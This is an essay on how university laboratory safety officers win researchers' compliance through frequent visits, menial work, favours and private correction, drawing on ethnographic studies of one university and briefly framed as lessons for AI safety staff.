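# How University Safety Officers Win Compliance Through Relationships, and What AI Safety Staff Can Learn From It

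## University safety offices and the gap between rules and laboratory practice

Federal, state and local rules govern how American university laboratories store, use and dispose of radioactive materials, viruses, toxins and hazardous chemicals. Universities have environmental health and safety (EHS) offices to see that laboratories follow these rules. EHS staff train researchers, inspect laboratories and advise on new experiments, but they do not run the laboratories. A scientist called the principal investigator (PI) heads each laboratory, is formally responsible for what happens in it, and usually ranks well above the safety officers who inspect it. AI safety staff, the employees of an AI developer who assess or reduce the risks of its models, face a similar difficulty because they depend on other teams to act on their advice.

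People lose eyes, limbs and sometimes their lives in laboratory accidents, as Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey point out in *Rank Has Its Privileges* (2022). Yet there is usually a gap between what a safety rule prescribes and what people do. Some of this is disobedience. Rules forbid eating and drinking in laboratories, but Huising found in *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015) that researchers hide their coffee cups in drawers. The rules themselves also contribute to the gap. Susan Silbey, a sociologist who spent about a decade studying how safety law enters laboratory work, gave MIT News an everyday example. Every laboratory must have a place for used chemicals, but a researcher at a fume hood, the ventilated cabinet that draws off vapours, may finish with one chemical after another while the collection area is 50 feet away. This raises the question of whether she must walk over each time or may keep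 a jar in the hood.

Writing a longer rule does not settle such questions for good. *Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) argues that manuals, checklists, training programmes and databases cannot anticipate everything that comes up in the laboratory. Scientists also know their materials mainly as ingredients of experiments, pay less attention to their effects on health or the environment, and do not always know the regulations. *Accountability infrastructures* (Huising and Silbey, 2021) goes further, arguing that organisations should expect the gap between rules and practice and keep managing it.

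### Who works in a safety office

The best-documented safety office is at a major research university in the eastern United States, known by the pseudonym Eastern University, which has more than 500 laboratories. For decades five groups of specialists staffed it: health physicists, who oversee radioactive materials; biosafety specialists, who oversee biological materials, including pathogens, toxins, fungi and prions; industrial hygienists, who deal with harmful exposures at work; safety professionals; and environmental managers.

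Specialists in the safety office help a laboratory obtain its licence, review its experimental procedures, train its members and inspect it. Staff also collect waste, deliver disposal containers, check equipment and respond to spills and accidents. At Eastern, the health physicists and biosafety officers all had at least a bachelor's degree, and most had a master's. All held or were working towards a professional accreditation that requires at least six years of experience.

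Much of a safety officer's skill is never written down. *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes biosafety officers as learning largely on the job, in a field where an estimated 54% of practitioners are over 50. If their knowledge is tacit, much of it may be lost when they retire.

### Why a scientist can ignore the safety office

On paper these specialists are powerful because they have formal authority, the official right to give instructions. At Eastern, no laboratory could work with radioisotopes or biological materials without an internal licence. The chief health physicist and the chief biosafety officer chaired the committees to which PIs submitted their protocols. A laboratory that broke the rules risked losing access to the material.

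Safety officers cannot assume that researchers will obey them. Huising points out that sociologists based their account of professional authority on doctors and lawyers, whose clients choose to come to them for help with a problem. The university assigns researchers to a safety officer they didn't ask for, and neither side can end the relationship. The officer's advice solves the university's problem with its regulators and often takes up the researcher's time. The officer also depends on researchers more than they depend on the officer, because an officer whose laboratories do not comply has failed at the job, while a PI who ignores the officer may still have an excellent year.

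According to Basbug and colleagues, PIs are protected by tenure and by their grants, which help pay for a university's basic functions. They are also protected because outsiders struggle to follow the science well enough to argue about it, and because lab managers and other staff stand between the PI and the inspector. A university administrator could in principle pressure a PI who does nothing about a bad inspection report, but the PI often has higher standing and the university needs the grants.

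When one of Eastern's health physicists came to a laboratory to announce new waste-disposal practices, a faculty member introduced him by saying, "This is Mike, and he is here to tell you about some bullshit." Mike and his colleagues understood that principal investigators had complete control over their laboratories and could make a safety officer's work difficult whenever they liked.

*Co-opting regulation*, a seventeen-month ethnography of one bioscience laboratory, describes researchers using their own judgement to combine safety rules with their expert practices, so that compliance depends on their willingness. The weakness of safety staff extends beyond one campus and one decade. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026) describes American biosafety professionals as often lacking the authority or structure to act decisively. That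 paper draws on conversations among biosafety professionals, compliance staff and researchers, so it partly reflects the profession's view of itself, but it fits what the ethnographers saw.

Some officers also have relational authority, Huising's term for the capacity to get people to comply voluntarily. Officers build it through repeated dealings with the people they oversee. Huising developed the idea by comparing Eastern's health physicists with its biosafety officers, who had much the same formal powers over the same laboratories but met very different responses.

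### The 1999 inspection of Eastern University

For half a century, Eastern's specialists largely managed themselves. Each group sent the university an annual report on its activities, and the university has no record of an event or mistake that upset the arrangement. Then in 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected the campus for five days as part of an initiative on higher education. Safety staff had tried and failed beforehand to convince administrators just below the top level that the visit mattered.

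The inspectors recorded more than 3,000 violations of federal laws on hazardous waste, air and water. According to Huising and Silbey, both the agency and the university regarded all but one as minor, though Huising later wrote that the inspectors found no major violations. Eastern had no history of spills, toxic emissions or radioactive leaks.

The inspectors mainly complained about organisation. One laboratory was a model of good practice, while another had no accidents but could not show how it prevented them. Nobody could trace a line of command from the bench through the specialist groups to the university's leadership, so nobody could say who was responsible for what. The EPA had no assurance that good results would last when it could not see how they were achieved.

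Eastern faced a fine and public embarrassment, so it negotiated a consent decree, a court-approved settlement in which an organisation promises changes without admitting a violation. The university agreed to create a management system within five years. Such a system consists of the manuals, checklists, roles, databases and audits that an organisation uses to regulate itself. Although the EPA had looked mostly at chemicals, senior administrators decided that the system should cover every kind of hazard. It therefore included the health physicists and biosafety officers, whose work had not prompted the decree.

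The new system centred on transferring responsibility for daily compliance to scientists and their departments. Specialists would still train people, help with licences and advise on unusual risks, but they would do so from a distance.

### Specialists, coordinators and managers

The reorganisation left three groups of safety staff on campus, and they are easy to confuse.

The specialists had the technical knowledge and were reluctant to share it. They had seen earlier management fads, and one said the way to handle a new one was to "ignore it until it goes away." They complied superficially with what managers required but kept working much as before.

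EHS coordinators were a new group of generalists, placed in academic departments to keep laboratories compliant day to day. One had been a hospital laboratory technician, and another had a master's degree in environmental studies but no extensive training in radioisotopes or biohazards. Coordinators reported to department chairs, who took little interest unless something went wrong. Most specialists treated them as unqualified intruders.

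The managers designed the system and supervised the specialists. They had formal authority but lacked the specialists' expertise, which made it hard for them to change work that the specialists declined to write down.

The same PI might hear from a health physicist about an isotope and from a coordinator about a blocked corridor. The two have different knowledge, bosses and reasons for visiting the lab, so evidence that an approach works for one does not necessarily apply to the other.

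### Keeping laboratories "close to compliant"

Huising and Silbey drew the idea of relational regulation from the coordinators. The term means keeping practice close to the rules by understanding and using the web of people, habits and facilities on which it depends. The coordinators say they aim for "close to compliant". They believe a working laboratory can't conform perfectly to an abstract rule, so they look for practice that stays within a narrow band around what the regulation specifies. Where the manuals left questions open, the coordinators worked out among themselves what that band should be.

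Huising and Silbey use "relational" to describe an officer who sees the university as a set of people and processes that affect one another, and who uses that knowledge to get the job done. They say explicitly that the relationship need not involve mutual respect, high-quality communication or shared goals. Warmth may help, but an officer could work this way with a PI who cannot stand him, provided he knows who really manages the waste and why the jar is in the hood.

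An inspector who enforces by citation records each departure from the written standard, reports the list to the PI and expects the PI to fix the problems. In the fume-hood case, this inspector might write up the unapproved jar. An officer practising relational regulation would be more likely to allow the jar and make sure that it does not block the vents. This deals with the hazard and lets the researcher keep working. It also gives the officer a good deal of discretion, and scholars of regulation have complained for decades that discretion leads to lax and uneven enforcement, or to regulators who serve the people they are supposed to control. That worry applies directly to safety staff who see the same scientists every week.

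Huising and Silbey hold that relational regulation works only where government inspectors or other auditors pose a credible threat of review. At Eastern, everyone knew the EPA was due to return. It came back in the seventh year after the decree, accepted that some rules were still not followed perfectly all the time, and lifted the decree because the university could now detect and respond to such lapses. This is decent evidence that "close to compliant" satisfied a regulator, but much weaker evidence about injuries, which were not the basis for the decision.

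Silbey told MIT News that the best results come when pragmatic staff work alongside colleagues who read the rules more strictly. Her example was Rodrigo Canales's study of microfinance in Mexico, in which branches with both flexible and rule-bound loan officers had the best repayment. Loan repayment is very different from laboratory safety, so the example makes her claim plausible but is weak evidence for it. Either way, relational regulation is a poor argument for abolishing citations, because it seems to work only when they remain possible.

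In a later review, Huising and Silbey (2018), in *From Nudge to Culture and Back Again*, place the approach among four levers that organisations use on the front line to get people to comply:

- Nudges work on the individual.
- Bureaucracy works through roles, rules and procedures.
- Relational governance works through the network of people.
- Organisational culture works through shared assumptions, values and artefacts.

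Lab coats illustrate the differences. Hanging them by the door is a nudge, and requiring them in writing and inspecting for compliance is bureaucracy. Relational governance is finding out that nobody wears them because the laundry takes two weeks, and then talking to the laundry. Once a newcomer without a coat feels underdressed, wearing one has become part of the lab's culture. Eastern's consent decree ordered more bureaucracy, and the coordinators found that they needed the network to make that bureaucracy work.

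### What the fieldwork covered

From 2001 through 2007, a team of ethnographers followed the creation of Eastern's management system. Each watched it from the position of a different group, such as scientists, administrators, specialists or the database's designers. Some sat in the committees that planned the system, while others worked in laboratories and waited for the plans to arrive. The team met weekly to compare notes. For their 2011 article, Huising and Silbey traced more than 30 compliance questions from when someone raised them until they were resolved.

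Other studies followed other people, and their methods differ enough that their findings should stay apart.

| Study | Whom it concerns | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Huising and Silbey (2011) | EHS coordinators at Eastern | Team observation, interviews and documents, 2001–2007 |
| Huising (2015) | Health physicists and biosafety officers at Eastern | Four months of near-daily shadowing, then visits over 22 months; 61 interviews; 71 laboratories that both groups oversaw |
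| Basbug and colleagues (2022) | PIs and the staff who inspect them, at a site named only as "The University" | 5,057 recorded violations in 236 laboratories, 2006–2010; 105 interviews |
| *Co-opting regulation* | Scientists in one bioscience laboratory | Seventeen months of ethnography |

Most of the detailed evidence on how safety officers win cooperation comes from one university, Eastern, where conditions were favourable. Huising and Silbey chose it because its leaders were committed to environmental performance and spent heavily on it, and they expected to see a management system working about as well as such systems can. That choice strengthens one of their conclusions, because if the gap between rules and practice reopened at Eastern, it will probably reopen in places with less money and goodwill. But it weakens the case that safety officers elsewhere can manage the gap through relationships.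 Eastern's coordinators had time, freedom and a federal agency due to return, and a university without those might see much less from the same efforts.

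## Getting regular access to laboratories through menial work

To keep practice close to the rules, an officer has to know what people in the laboratory do, and much of that is never reported to the safety office in writing. Researchers have little reason to let an officer come in just to watch. Eastern's health physicists had a good excuse to come in because they collected the radioactive waste themselves, while the biosafety officers paid a contractor to collect the biological waste. Huising traced much of what later happened to the two groups to this choice about who collected the waste.

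### Two groups of officers in the same 71 laboratories

Researchers in 71 of Eastern's laboratories used both radioisotopes and biological materials, so they dealt with both groups of officers. Most of these laboratories worked in biology, bioengineering, cancer research or neuroscience. The two groups had parallel legal duties and similar qualifications. Because Huising compared them only in the laboratories they shared, she could rule out that one group worked with more agreeable scientists.

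During her four months of shadowing, Huising also worked alongside both groups, collecting waste, organising storage rooms and delivering supplies. On return visits over 22 months, she attended meetings and followed up unresolved compliance questions. She recorded 95 informal conversations in addition to the 61 formal interviews.

Huising began to study relationships only after she noticed that researchers grumbled about both groups but managers kept hearing complaints about only one. She went back through her notes to find out why, then discussed her observations with one specialist from each group and two coordinators. This is a sensible way to find an explanation but a weak test of it, because the supporting evidence comes from the same notes. She formally interviewed specialists, coordinators and directors, so her account of the researchers' side rests mainly on what she saw and heard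 in and around their laboratories.

### Who took away the waste

Both groups handled licensing, protocol reviews, training and annual inspections. They differed in what they did with the rest of the job.

| Task | Health physicists | Biosafety officers |
|---|---|---|
| Waste | Collected, stored and shipped it themselves | Left laboratories to sterilise it and set it out, and hired a contractor to collect it |
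| Containers and supplies | Delivered them | Left laboratories to buy their own |
| Equipment | Calibrated the Geiger counters | Left autoclaves (sterilisers) to the laboratories and eyewash stations to the facilities department |
| Routine checks | Tested for contamination at least every two weeks | Relied on the annual inspection |
| Spills and emergencies | Responded themselves | Hired contractors case by case |

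On a routine check, a health physicist went round with a Geiger counter and wiped floors and sinks for samples to analyse later. During the visit, the physicist could also see whether the radioactive material was locked up and the signs were in place, and whether anyone was eating at the bench.

Huising attributes the split to the groups' founders, who had different ideas about what the job included. The university was willing to pay for both approaches. The health physicists started in 1949 and the biosafety officers in 1977, each when only a handful of laboratories used the materials they oversaw. Neither group changed its view of the job as the numbers grew to well over 100 laboratories using radioisotopes and well over 200 using biological materials.

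Huising points out that health physics and biosafety groups at other universities divide the work in various ways, so neither the law nor the material forces the arrangement she found. This counts against the explanation that radiation simply requires more visits. Caseload is harder to rule out, because the biosafety officers had about twice as many laboratories to cover. Even if that did not cause their original choice, it would have made it hard to reverse.

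### Why professions usually give this work away

Huising calls the health physicists' menial tasks scut work. The term comes from hospitals, where it covers jobs that someone with less training could do, such as moving patients. In her usage, scut work displays no expertise and brings professionals into contact with clients, who see them doing something difficult or dirty. A surgeon's work is also dirty, but it doesn't count because it takes great skill.

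Sociologists have long held that a profession does better without menial work. Everett Hughes, writing in the 1950s, called getting rid of it "hiving off", and Andrew Abbott developed the idea in his 1988 account of how professions compete. They reasoned that clients obey professionals because they believe in their expertise. Anyone who sees an expert emptying bins may begin to doubt that expertise, so experts should delegate such tasks and spend the time on work that impresses people. Many professionals also assume they have nothing to learn from menial work.

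The argument works best for clients who seek help, and Eastern's researchers had not sought it. Showing them more expertise did little to make them welcome the advice. The biosafety officers roughly followed the theory, but they lost control of several tasks when Eastern reorganised its safety work, while the health physicists kept all of theirs.

This counts against the general rule that a profession gains by delegating menial work, but it falls well short of showing that every profession should keep such work. For more than twenty years the biosafety officers suffered no visible harm from delegating, and before the reorganisation the two groups' choices had produced no difference in recorded accidents or failures. The health physicists did demonstrably gain cooperation and control over their own work.

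### How many visits this takes

Huising puts the health physicists' visits at two or three a month per laboratory, or 24 to 36 a year. Across the 71 shared laboratories, that comes to about 1,700 to 2,560 visits a year, or seven to ten a day over some 250 working days. The biosafety officers saw each laboratory once or twice a year, for the annual inspection and the annual training session, for a total of 71 to 142 contacts. Each laboratory therefore saw its health physicists 12 to 36 times as often as its biosafety officers. The gap may be larger still, because Huising elsewhere describes the health physicists as being in the laboratories "almost weekly".

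The biosafety officers' schedule was not obviously negligent. *Laboratory safety*, a guide from the University of Victoria in Canada, requires each department or PI to carry out at least one formal self-inspection a year, with less formal checks in between.

Huising does not report how long a visit took or how many health physicists Eastern employed, so any estimate of the staff time requires an assumption. If a visit takes half an hour, including the walk, visiting the 71 laboratories would take about 850 to 1,280 hours a year, or between half and three-quarters of a full-time job of 1,800 hours. If a visit takes an hour, it would take roughly one to one and a half full-time jobs. For the biosafety officers to visit 200 laboratories as often, at an hour each, the university would have needed three or four people working full-time on visits alone.

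Eastern would have spent some of this money anyway, because somebody has to remove the waste. Under the biosafety officers' arrangement, the university paid a contractor to do it and researchers ran the autoclave themselves. A health physicist could collect waste, check for contamination and look around the lab in one trip. Still, the labour was far from free. When managers later asked the health physicists to take over collecting biological sharps (needles, pipettes and broken glass), the group agreed in exchange for more staff and money.

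### What an officer learns by being there

A health physicist with 40 years at Eastern told Huising, "Labs have a rhythm and a mood. You can see the tenseness on people." Tension could mean that a laboratory was about to publish or close to a major discovery. The physicist had learned that people under this pressure make mistakes, and so visited these laboratories more often. An inspector who came once a year would notice the tension only by luck.

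The health physicists pooled what they saw into what Huising calls a verbal dossier on each laboratory. They knew which laboratories had a standing order for waste collection and which ones phoned and expected somebody at once. They also knew who was new, who had slept through the training, and which laboratories did not care about the rules and never would. These problems call for different responses, because explaining a disposal rule helps a newcomer who has misunderstood it but not a laboratory that understands the rule and ignores it.

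Regular visits also gave them a sense of proportion. One health physicist said that a coffee cup in a laboratory's bin was no reason to take things too far, because you have to balance small things against big ones. A biosafety officer who found a six-pack of beer in a laboratory fridge during the holidays went straight to the PI and treated it as a serious deviation. The officer may have been right about the rule, but someone who visits once a year can't tell whether the beer is a one-off or a sign of a careless laboratory.

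The biosafety officers learned about the laboratories by reading research protocols, following the groups' web pages and keeping up with journals such as *Cell* and *The Lancet*. Before reviewing a protocol involving a new vector, an organism that carries pathogens between hosts, one officer read the recent findings on it. An officer needs this knowledge to assign a laboratory one of the four biosafety levels, and could not get it just by emptying bins. The health physicists also reviewed protocols, so they could compare the written account with what they saw.

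Protocols and published papers leave out most of what researchers do in a day. "Biology is just about doing the experiment over and over until it works," a postdoctoral researcher told one health physicist after several weeks of round-the-clock work. Researchers adjust the written procedure as they go, wash dishes, repair machines and compete for bench space, and they follow or break the safety rules while doing this work. A new graduate student once asked a biosafety officer where to put a needle that had both blood and radioisotopes on it. Such mixed waste is common in laboratories, but the officer gave a wrong answer, even after several clarifying questions.

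The biosafety group's contractors sometimes found boxes of biological sharps outside laboratories that had never produced such waste before, and they told a junior officer. He visited the laboratories and found several that were using pathogens without the office's knowledge. He suggested that the officers might learn more by collecting the sharps themselves. A colleague objected that laboratories were already required to register, but these laboratories had not done so.

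Health physicists also learned how researchers saw them. Researchers sometimes called them a nuisance and worse, and one health physicist admitted that researchers laughed at them after they left. The biosafety officers hoped researchers would see them as peers, and one was nearly hit by a car while running across a street to greet a famous PI. The biosafety officers focused mostly on PIs and met everyone else about once a year. The health physicists knew that a laboratory's daily compliance depended on its technicians, students and postdocs, and that if they upset a graduate student, the PI would hear about it at the next laboratory meeting.

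### How frequent contact changes the way researchers see inspectors

In *Governing Inside the Organization*, Gray and Silbey (2014) studied regulation from the perspective of the people being inspected. They drew on Garry Gray's five months as a production worker in a Canadian steel plant, interviews with 158 truck drivers, and research in university laboratories, including the fieldwork at Eastern. In all three settings, workers saw a regulator as a threat, an ally or an obstacle, depending on their own expertise and autonomy and on how often they dealt with the regulator.

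People with little power who rarely met an inspector tended to see inspectors as a threat and worked hard to look compliant. When visitors toured the steel plant, the oil disappeared from the floor and the guards went back on the machines. By the next day, the oil was back and the guards were off again. Laboratory workers cleaned up before their semiannual inspections, sometimes so frantically that they poured incompatible chemicals into one container. This caused a few small explosions and noxious fumes that took hours to subside. Rare, announced inspections can therefore create hazards. Nobody could have prepared this way for a health physicist who came unannounced every couple of weeks.

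Professors were more likely to see regulators as an obstacle. They had expertise and secure jobs, and many described safety staff as incompetent after little or no face-to-face contact with them. Senior scientists often avoided calling the safety office until something had gone wrong, so the first meeting tended to go badly. One professor pried up a cracked tile in his office, found asbestos and called for help. He then threw the safety staff out because he had meetings there that afternoon, and they decided to seal the office for a week. An administrator who knew both sides turned instead to the facilities department, which repaired the floor the next day.

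Those who saw the regulator as an ally had usually dealt with the same person many times. Eastern's compliance managers met the EPA's lawyers much more often than the twice a year that the consent decree required. They asked what other universities had tried, and the two sides swapped stories about arrogant professors. Eastern's own attorney rarely spoke to the EPA outside the semiannual reports, and he stayed hostile to the end. The EPA's attorney eventually asked, "Am I the enemy?" The managers and Eastern's attorney were dealing with the same agency over the same decree, but they differed in more than how often they spoke to it. The attorney also knew less about laboratory hazards and had a job that rewards suspicion, and he may have kept his distance because he was already hostile.

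Contact also does little for an inspector who doesn't understand the work. Gray and Silbey cite the inspectors of offshore oil rigs who admitted, after the BP oil spill, that they knew nothing about cementing wells and had to trust the companies. The repeated dealings that build cooperation can also lead regulators to serve the people they inspect, although Gray and Silbey saw no case of this in their fieldwork. They hypothesize that people comply more when they see a regulator as an ally, but they did not test this. Their study supports the claim that contact goes with goodwill, but it doesn't show how much contact improves safety.

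*Starting LSTs* (2021), from the American Chemical Society's Division of Chemical Health and Safety, describes laboratory safety teams, in which student researchers work on safety in their own departments. Most teams cooperate with safety staff, but a small number avoid them, and some people involved see the safety office mainly as "the police". Meanwhile, safety professionals have been trying to move from policing departments to working in partnership with them.

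### What the work costs the officer

The health physicists did not look like experts. They wore clothes and shoes they could get dirty and were more likely to carry tools than laptops, while the biosafety officers wore office clothes and never got dirty. Huising remarks that researchers would probably be surprised to learn that the man lying under the bench to check a sink trap had a PhD in nuclear medicine.

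The other drawback was rude treatment. Some researchers warmed to the health physicists after a few years, but new students and postdocs kept arriving, so there was always someone who did not yet respect the job. One health physicist asked, "What do I care what others might think?" Huising judges the trade worthwhile overall.

Others in the field may care more. In an episode of The Safety of Work, a podcast by two safety researchers at Griffith University in Australia, the hosts discussed how safety professionals see themselves. The professionals valued belonging and involvement but also said they needed authority for parts of the job, and those with a university education tended to see authority as important to being a professional. A safety office that asks such people to move waste drums may have trouble hiring them, or they may quietly hand the drums to somebody else.

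### Where the approach may not carry over

Huising says her findings depend on several conditions. The researchers outranked the officers, and she suspects that expertise alone may be enough to make clients comply when they rank below the professional. The researchers also did not want to take over the officers' jobs, as a rival profession might. Complaints harmed the biosafety officers only because the new management system let managers collect them.

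The most practical condition for this approach is that the menial work is available. At Eastern, no organised group of assistants stood between the health physicists and the laboratories. Pharmacists, doctors and lawyers usually have such assistants, who already handle routine contact with clients and would not welcome a senior professional taking it back. Huising suggests that professionals in this position make sure their assistants pass on good information, or find another source. The biosafety group's junior officer already did a little of this with his waste contractors.

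Some laboratories and departments already have people who do parts of this work. The ACS Division of Chemical Health and Safety's *Resources for improving safety culture training and awareness in the academic laboratory* (2022) describes a chemistry department at the University of Minnesota where members of its safety committee make regular spot checks on protective equipment. A safety officer who did the same rounds would duplicate their work, and might do better to join them.

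Safety practitioners disagreed about how useful Huising's paper was. In September 2020 an online journal club discussed it in two groups of seven, and the ACS Division of Chemical Health and Safety's *Scut Work and Safety Roles in the Lab* (2020) records what they said. One group's notes describe the paper as "Good in theory, but not in reality". Its members found it hard to imagine a safety office that didn't do all the kinds of work Huising describes, and the notes also say that laboratory managers want to do much of it themselves. The other group found the conclusion "not at all surprising", and a participant complained that safety staff did not really know what went on in the laboratories. Fourteen people who chose to attend a safety discussion are too few and too self-selected to represent the profession, but they raised problems that Eastern's health physicists seem mostly not to have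 had.

Differing schedules make it harder for safety staff to get to know the people who work in laboratories. Safety staff keep business hours, while graduate students spend much of the day teaching and do most of their laboratory work outside those hours. Staff turnover is another obstacle. Large research departments in the 1980s and 1990s had career technicians who stayed for about 20 years, remembered what had gone wrong before and often looked after safety. One participant thought budget cuts after 2008 had largely eliminated these posts. Where the posts have gone, a visiting officer has nobody permanent to get to know.

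Advice to visit people in person is common. Bob Emery, a professor of occupational health, told Lab Manager that anybody who wants a better safety culture should meet laboratory staff in their own workspace and listen to them. A former safety officer in the journal club had tried something similar by knocking on doors, but often found the laboratory empty or occupied by one person who knew only about their own work. The officer also began reading the research posters in the hallways for clues about what hazards might be inside the laboratories.

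## Winning cooperation through favours, private correction and listening

Eastern's health physicists visited the laboratories often, but this alone did not make researchers obey them. Researchers still joked about them and resented their rules. According to Huising, the health physicists won compliance by doing favours, correcting mistakes privately on the spot, and listening to complaints about rules they had no intention of dropping. The biosafety officers could have done the same but rarely did.

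### Favours and what they bought

Most of the favours were small. Health physicists wiped up minor spills that researchers should have cleaned themselves, took people to get medical care, and helped with leaking sinks. One said that on a delivery you bring more than the basics and look around to see what else the laboratory might need, such as extra containers.

A bigger chance came when the biology department had to move several laboratories and asked the safety specialists to explain the process. Chemical and biological materials took up 70 minutes of the meeting. The biosafety officers would not do the moving themselves, and they did not trust graduate students to do it or faculty members to supervise. The department would therefore have to hire expensive outside technicians and consultants. The chair then asked whether radioisotopes would need a second meeting, and the health physicist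 replied that he needed less than five minutes.

He asked the department to set a schedule and to stop all radioactive work two days before the move. His group would survey the laboratories on the first day and check the packaging on the second. It would then move the material and set up the new rooms so that researchers could start work as soon as they arrived. He could help only if the department promised him the two days.

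The health physicist volunteered his group's labour but kept the safety steps. He also told the meeting that he trusted the students and faculty, which was easy to say because his own staff would be handling the material. The biosafety officers may have been right to doubt that students could move hazardous material safely. But they left the department to deal with the consequences, whereas the health physicist solved the problem for it.

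A faculty member and the department's administrator thanked him afterwards. "You are the only one who ever sticks up for us," they said, and the faculty member later became welcoming when he worked in that laboratory. But the people responsible for moving the other materials were angry with him. A safety officer who is more helpful than his colleagues can gain goodwill from researchers but anger those colleagues.

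The health physicists did another favour for one of the more demanding professors, who was losing space during building renovations. He cornered one of them and asked about a laboratory the group used in the basement of the building next door. Within a few days they had decided to lend it to him despite the inconvenience, and they carried his refrigerators and equipment over. In return, he told the health physicist things about the faculty and several departments that the health physicist called invaluable. When the professor retired, he thanked the health physicist for all his help, without realising how helpful he had been himself.

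The most senior health physicist once climbed into a vent room to change exhaust filters that were interfering with the fume hoods in several laboratories. The work was hard, very dirty and had nothing to do with radioisotopes. An outside contractor would have taken several days to come, and the laboratories understood the work as a favour.

Huising explains this as an exchange. The health physicist gives help that often lies outside his duties and requires no expertise. Most researchers feel indebted and return the favour by tolerating small irritations, keeping him informed, and accepting later demands they would otherwise resist. The health physicists expected these ties to help them in future struggles within the university, and one said that personal relations were the only way to do the job well.

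The biosafety officers also wanted researchers to need them, in this case for their knowledge. At a meeting about a new research institute, one officer used a style that people at Eastern called the "shotgun blast". The officer spent 90 minutes going through the requirements for licences, waste containers, signs, stickers, bins, bags and training, with no written instructions. The institute's lab manager wrote quickly to keep up and finished with a list of 19 things he would have to do himself.

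Nothing suggests that any of the 19 items was wrong or unnecessary, and a health physicist would probably have brought some of the bins and signs. Even so, a decent handout would have spared the manager much of the trouble without any relationship. After the institute opened, the university's managers heard complaints about how hard it was to get this information, and they made the biosafety officers write the procedure down. Lab managers could then set up a laboratory largely without the officers' help.

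### The precedent from a gypsum plant

Huising likens the health physicists' favours to the "indulgency pattern", a term from the sociologist Alvin Gouldner's study of an American gypsum plant between 1948 and 1951. Burawoy (1982), in *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology*, describes it as a regime in which managers won cooperation and loyalty through leniency and paternalism. They had few rules and rarely enforced them. Workers could move between jobs, and injured workers could recover in the sample room.

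In both places, people with formal authority did favours they did not have to do and received cooperation they could not easily have ordered. The plant's managers mostly did this by not enforcing rules, while the health physicists mostly offered labour and space and kept the rules in place. Huising also cites Anteby's (2008) *Identity Incentives as an Engaging Form of Control*, a study of a French aeronautic plant that is closer to Gouldner's case. Managers there tolerated workers using company time, tools and materials to make things for themselves.

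The gypsum plant's arrangement broke down after a new manager, whom Gouldner called Peel, brought in more rules, formal discipline and closer supervision. Workers lost their motivation to obey, and under Peel's successor they went on an unofficial strike. Gouldner attributed much of this to the change of manager. Burawoy doubts this explanation, because the plant had changed managers six times in 24 years and only the last change had threatened the indulgency pattern. He points to new machinery and tougher competition after the war.

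If Burawoy is right, goodwill based on favours can survive many staff changes and still collapse when the organisation comes under pressure. People also come to rely on favours, so a safety office that stopped collecting waste to save money might leave researchers angrier than if it had never collected any.

### Correcting a mistake where it happened

On another visit, a health physicist found a contaminated hypodermic needle in the trash without a protective container. He spoke to a researcher in the laboratory instead of reporting it to the PI. The researcher told him that they had been taught to do it this way and that the training was confusing and badly delivered.

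He listened for several minutes, then told her that his office would retrain the whole laboratory, and that the laboratory itself would move all the sharps from the bag into a proper container, which he would leave with her. She apologised, but went on complaining that nobody gave them enough information about waste. He kept listening, admitted that this might be a problem, and left his number. He followed up with the lab manager a few days later, and within a week the health physicists had retrained the laboratory.

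He gave way about the training but made the laboratory sort the sharps itself, although health physicists sometimes cleaned up spills for researchers. Perhaps he did so because people who have sorted sharps themselves are more likely to remember where they go. This was also the most hazardous step, since somebody had to get loose needles out of a bag, and Huising does not record how they did it.

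Because the correction was not part of an inspection, it stayed between the health physicist and the laboratory. The researcher did not lose face, and managers never heard about the needle. One health physicist described the general policy as fixing whatever you find, so that nobody complains and nobody outside the laboratory knows. Keeping a correction private makes it easier to accept, but leaves no record for others to learn from.

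The health physicists could be blunt, as when one told a researcher that a container of radioactive phosphorus was "hot" and needed wiping down. They also got to know the laboratory well enough to tell which researchers they had to threaten and which they only needed to tease in front of colleagues.

Researchers made similar mistakes with biological sharps, but the biosafety officers checked for them only at the annual inspection and responded with formal reprimands. The officers' waste contractor required laboratories to put sharps in large red boxes lined with plastic bags and leave the boxes in the hall. Officers warned laboratories about overflowing boxes and old waste. Outside one laboratory, the emptied boxes had stood so long that students were using them as ordinary bins. Officers reprimanded another laboratory for putting sharps coated with chemicals in the box for biological sharps.

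According to Huising, the researchers were truly confused. One lab manager complained that the rules for sharps changed depending on whether they carried chemicals, biological material or both, and said, "If you want compliance, you have to have some standards." Reprimanding these people for breaking a rule did not help much when they could not work out what the rule was.

The comparison is imperfect. The health physicist was dealing with one bag in one laboratory, and his group ran its own disposal system. The biosafety officers had to explain a contractor's requirements as well as their own, and a more sympathetic officer would have had to explain the same awkward rules. But an officer who visited every fortnight would have discovered the confusion long before the next annual inspection, and could have done something about the rules.

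### The rule that laboratory doors must stay closed

Both groups required researchers to keep laboratory doors closed at all times and to lock them when the room was empty. The health physicists applied this to any laboratory with radioactive material, and the biosafety officers to any laboratory at biosafety level 2 or above. Both wrote the rule into laboratories' licences and explained it at training sessions and inspections.

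Researchers hated having to keep laboratory doors closed because they constantly left the room with their hands full to use freezers, warm rooms and storerooms. One said that people in her laboratory would have to get up and close the doors about 40 times a day. She also argued that the rule was dangerous, because someone who has to open a door while carrying chemicals is more likely to spill them.

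When a health physicist found a door open and said so, people around the room would join in with complaints. Once, he smiled, listened and agreed that the rule was annoying, but said they had to follow it if they wanted to use these materials. The researcher said she would try. He pointed at her with a big grin and said, "I'm watching you." Over the next two days he came back, put his head round the door and waved.

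He sympathised with the researchers but did not exempt them from the rule. His sympathy was credible because the rule was a nuisance to him too. Health physicists had to put down packages and manoeuvre carts through the same closed doors, and if a door was locked they had to wait or come back later. They also touched those doors, so any contamination there was a problem for them too. They accepted that they would have this conversation many times.

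The biosafety officers admonished laboratories once a year for open doors. Researchers complained to each other and to their PIs, but the officers did not know that the rule was unpopular or why it was hard to follow. Once the new management system gave researchers somewhere to take the complaint, department coordinators brought it to the EHS manager and asked which regulation required closed doors.

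The biosafety officers admitted that none did. They had made the rule on their own professional judgement. The coordinators recommended abolishing it. The argument ended with a seven-page operating procedure, a changed policy and new signs at every level 2 laboratory in the university. One biosafety officer said that this "undercut our authority."

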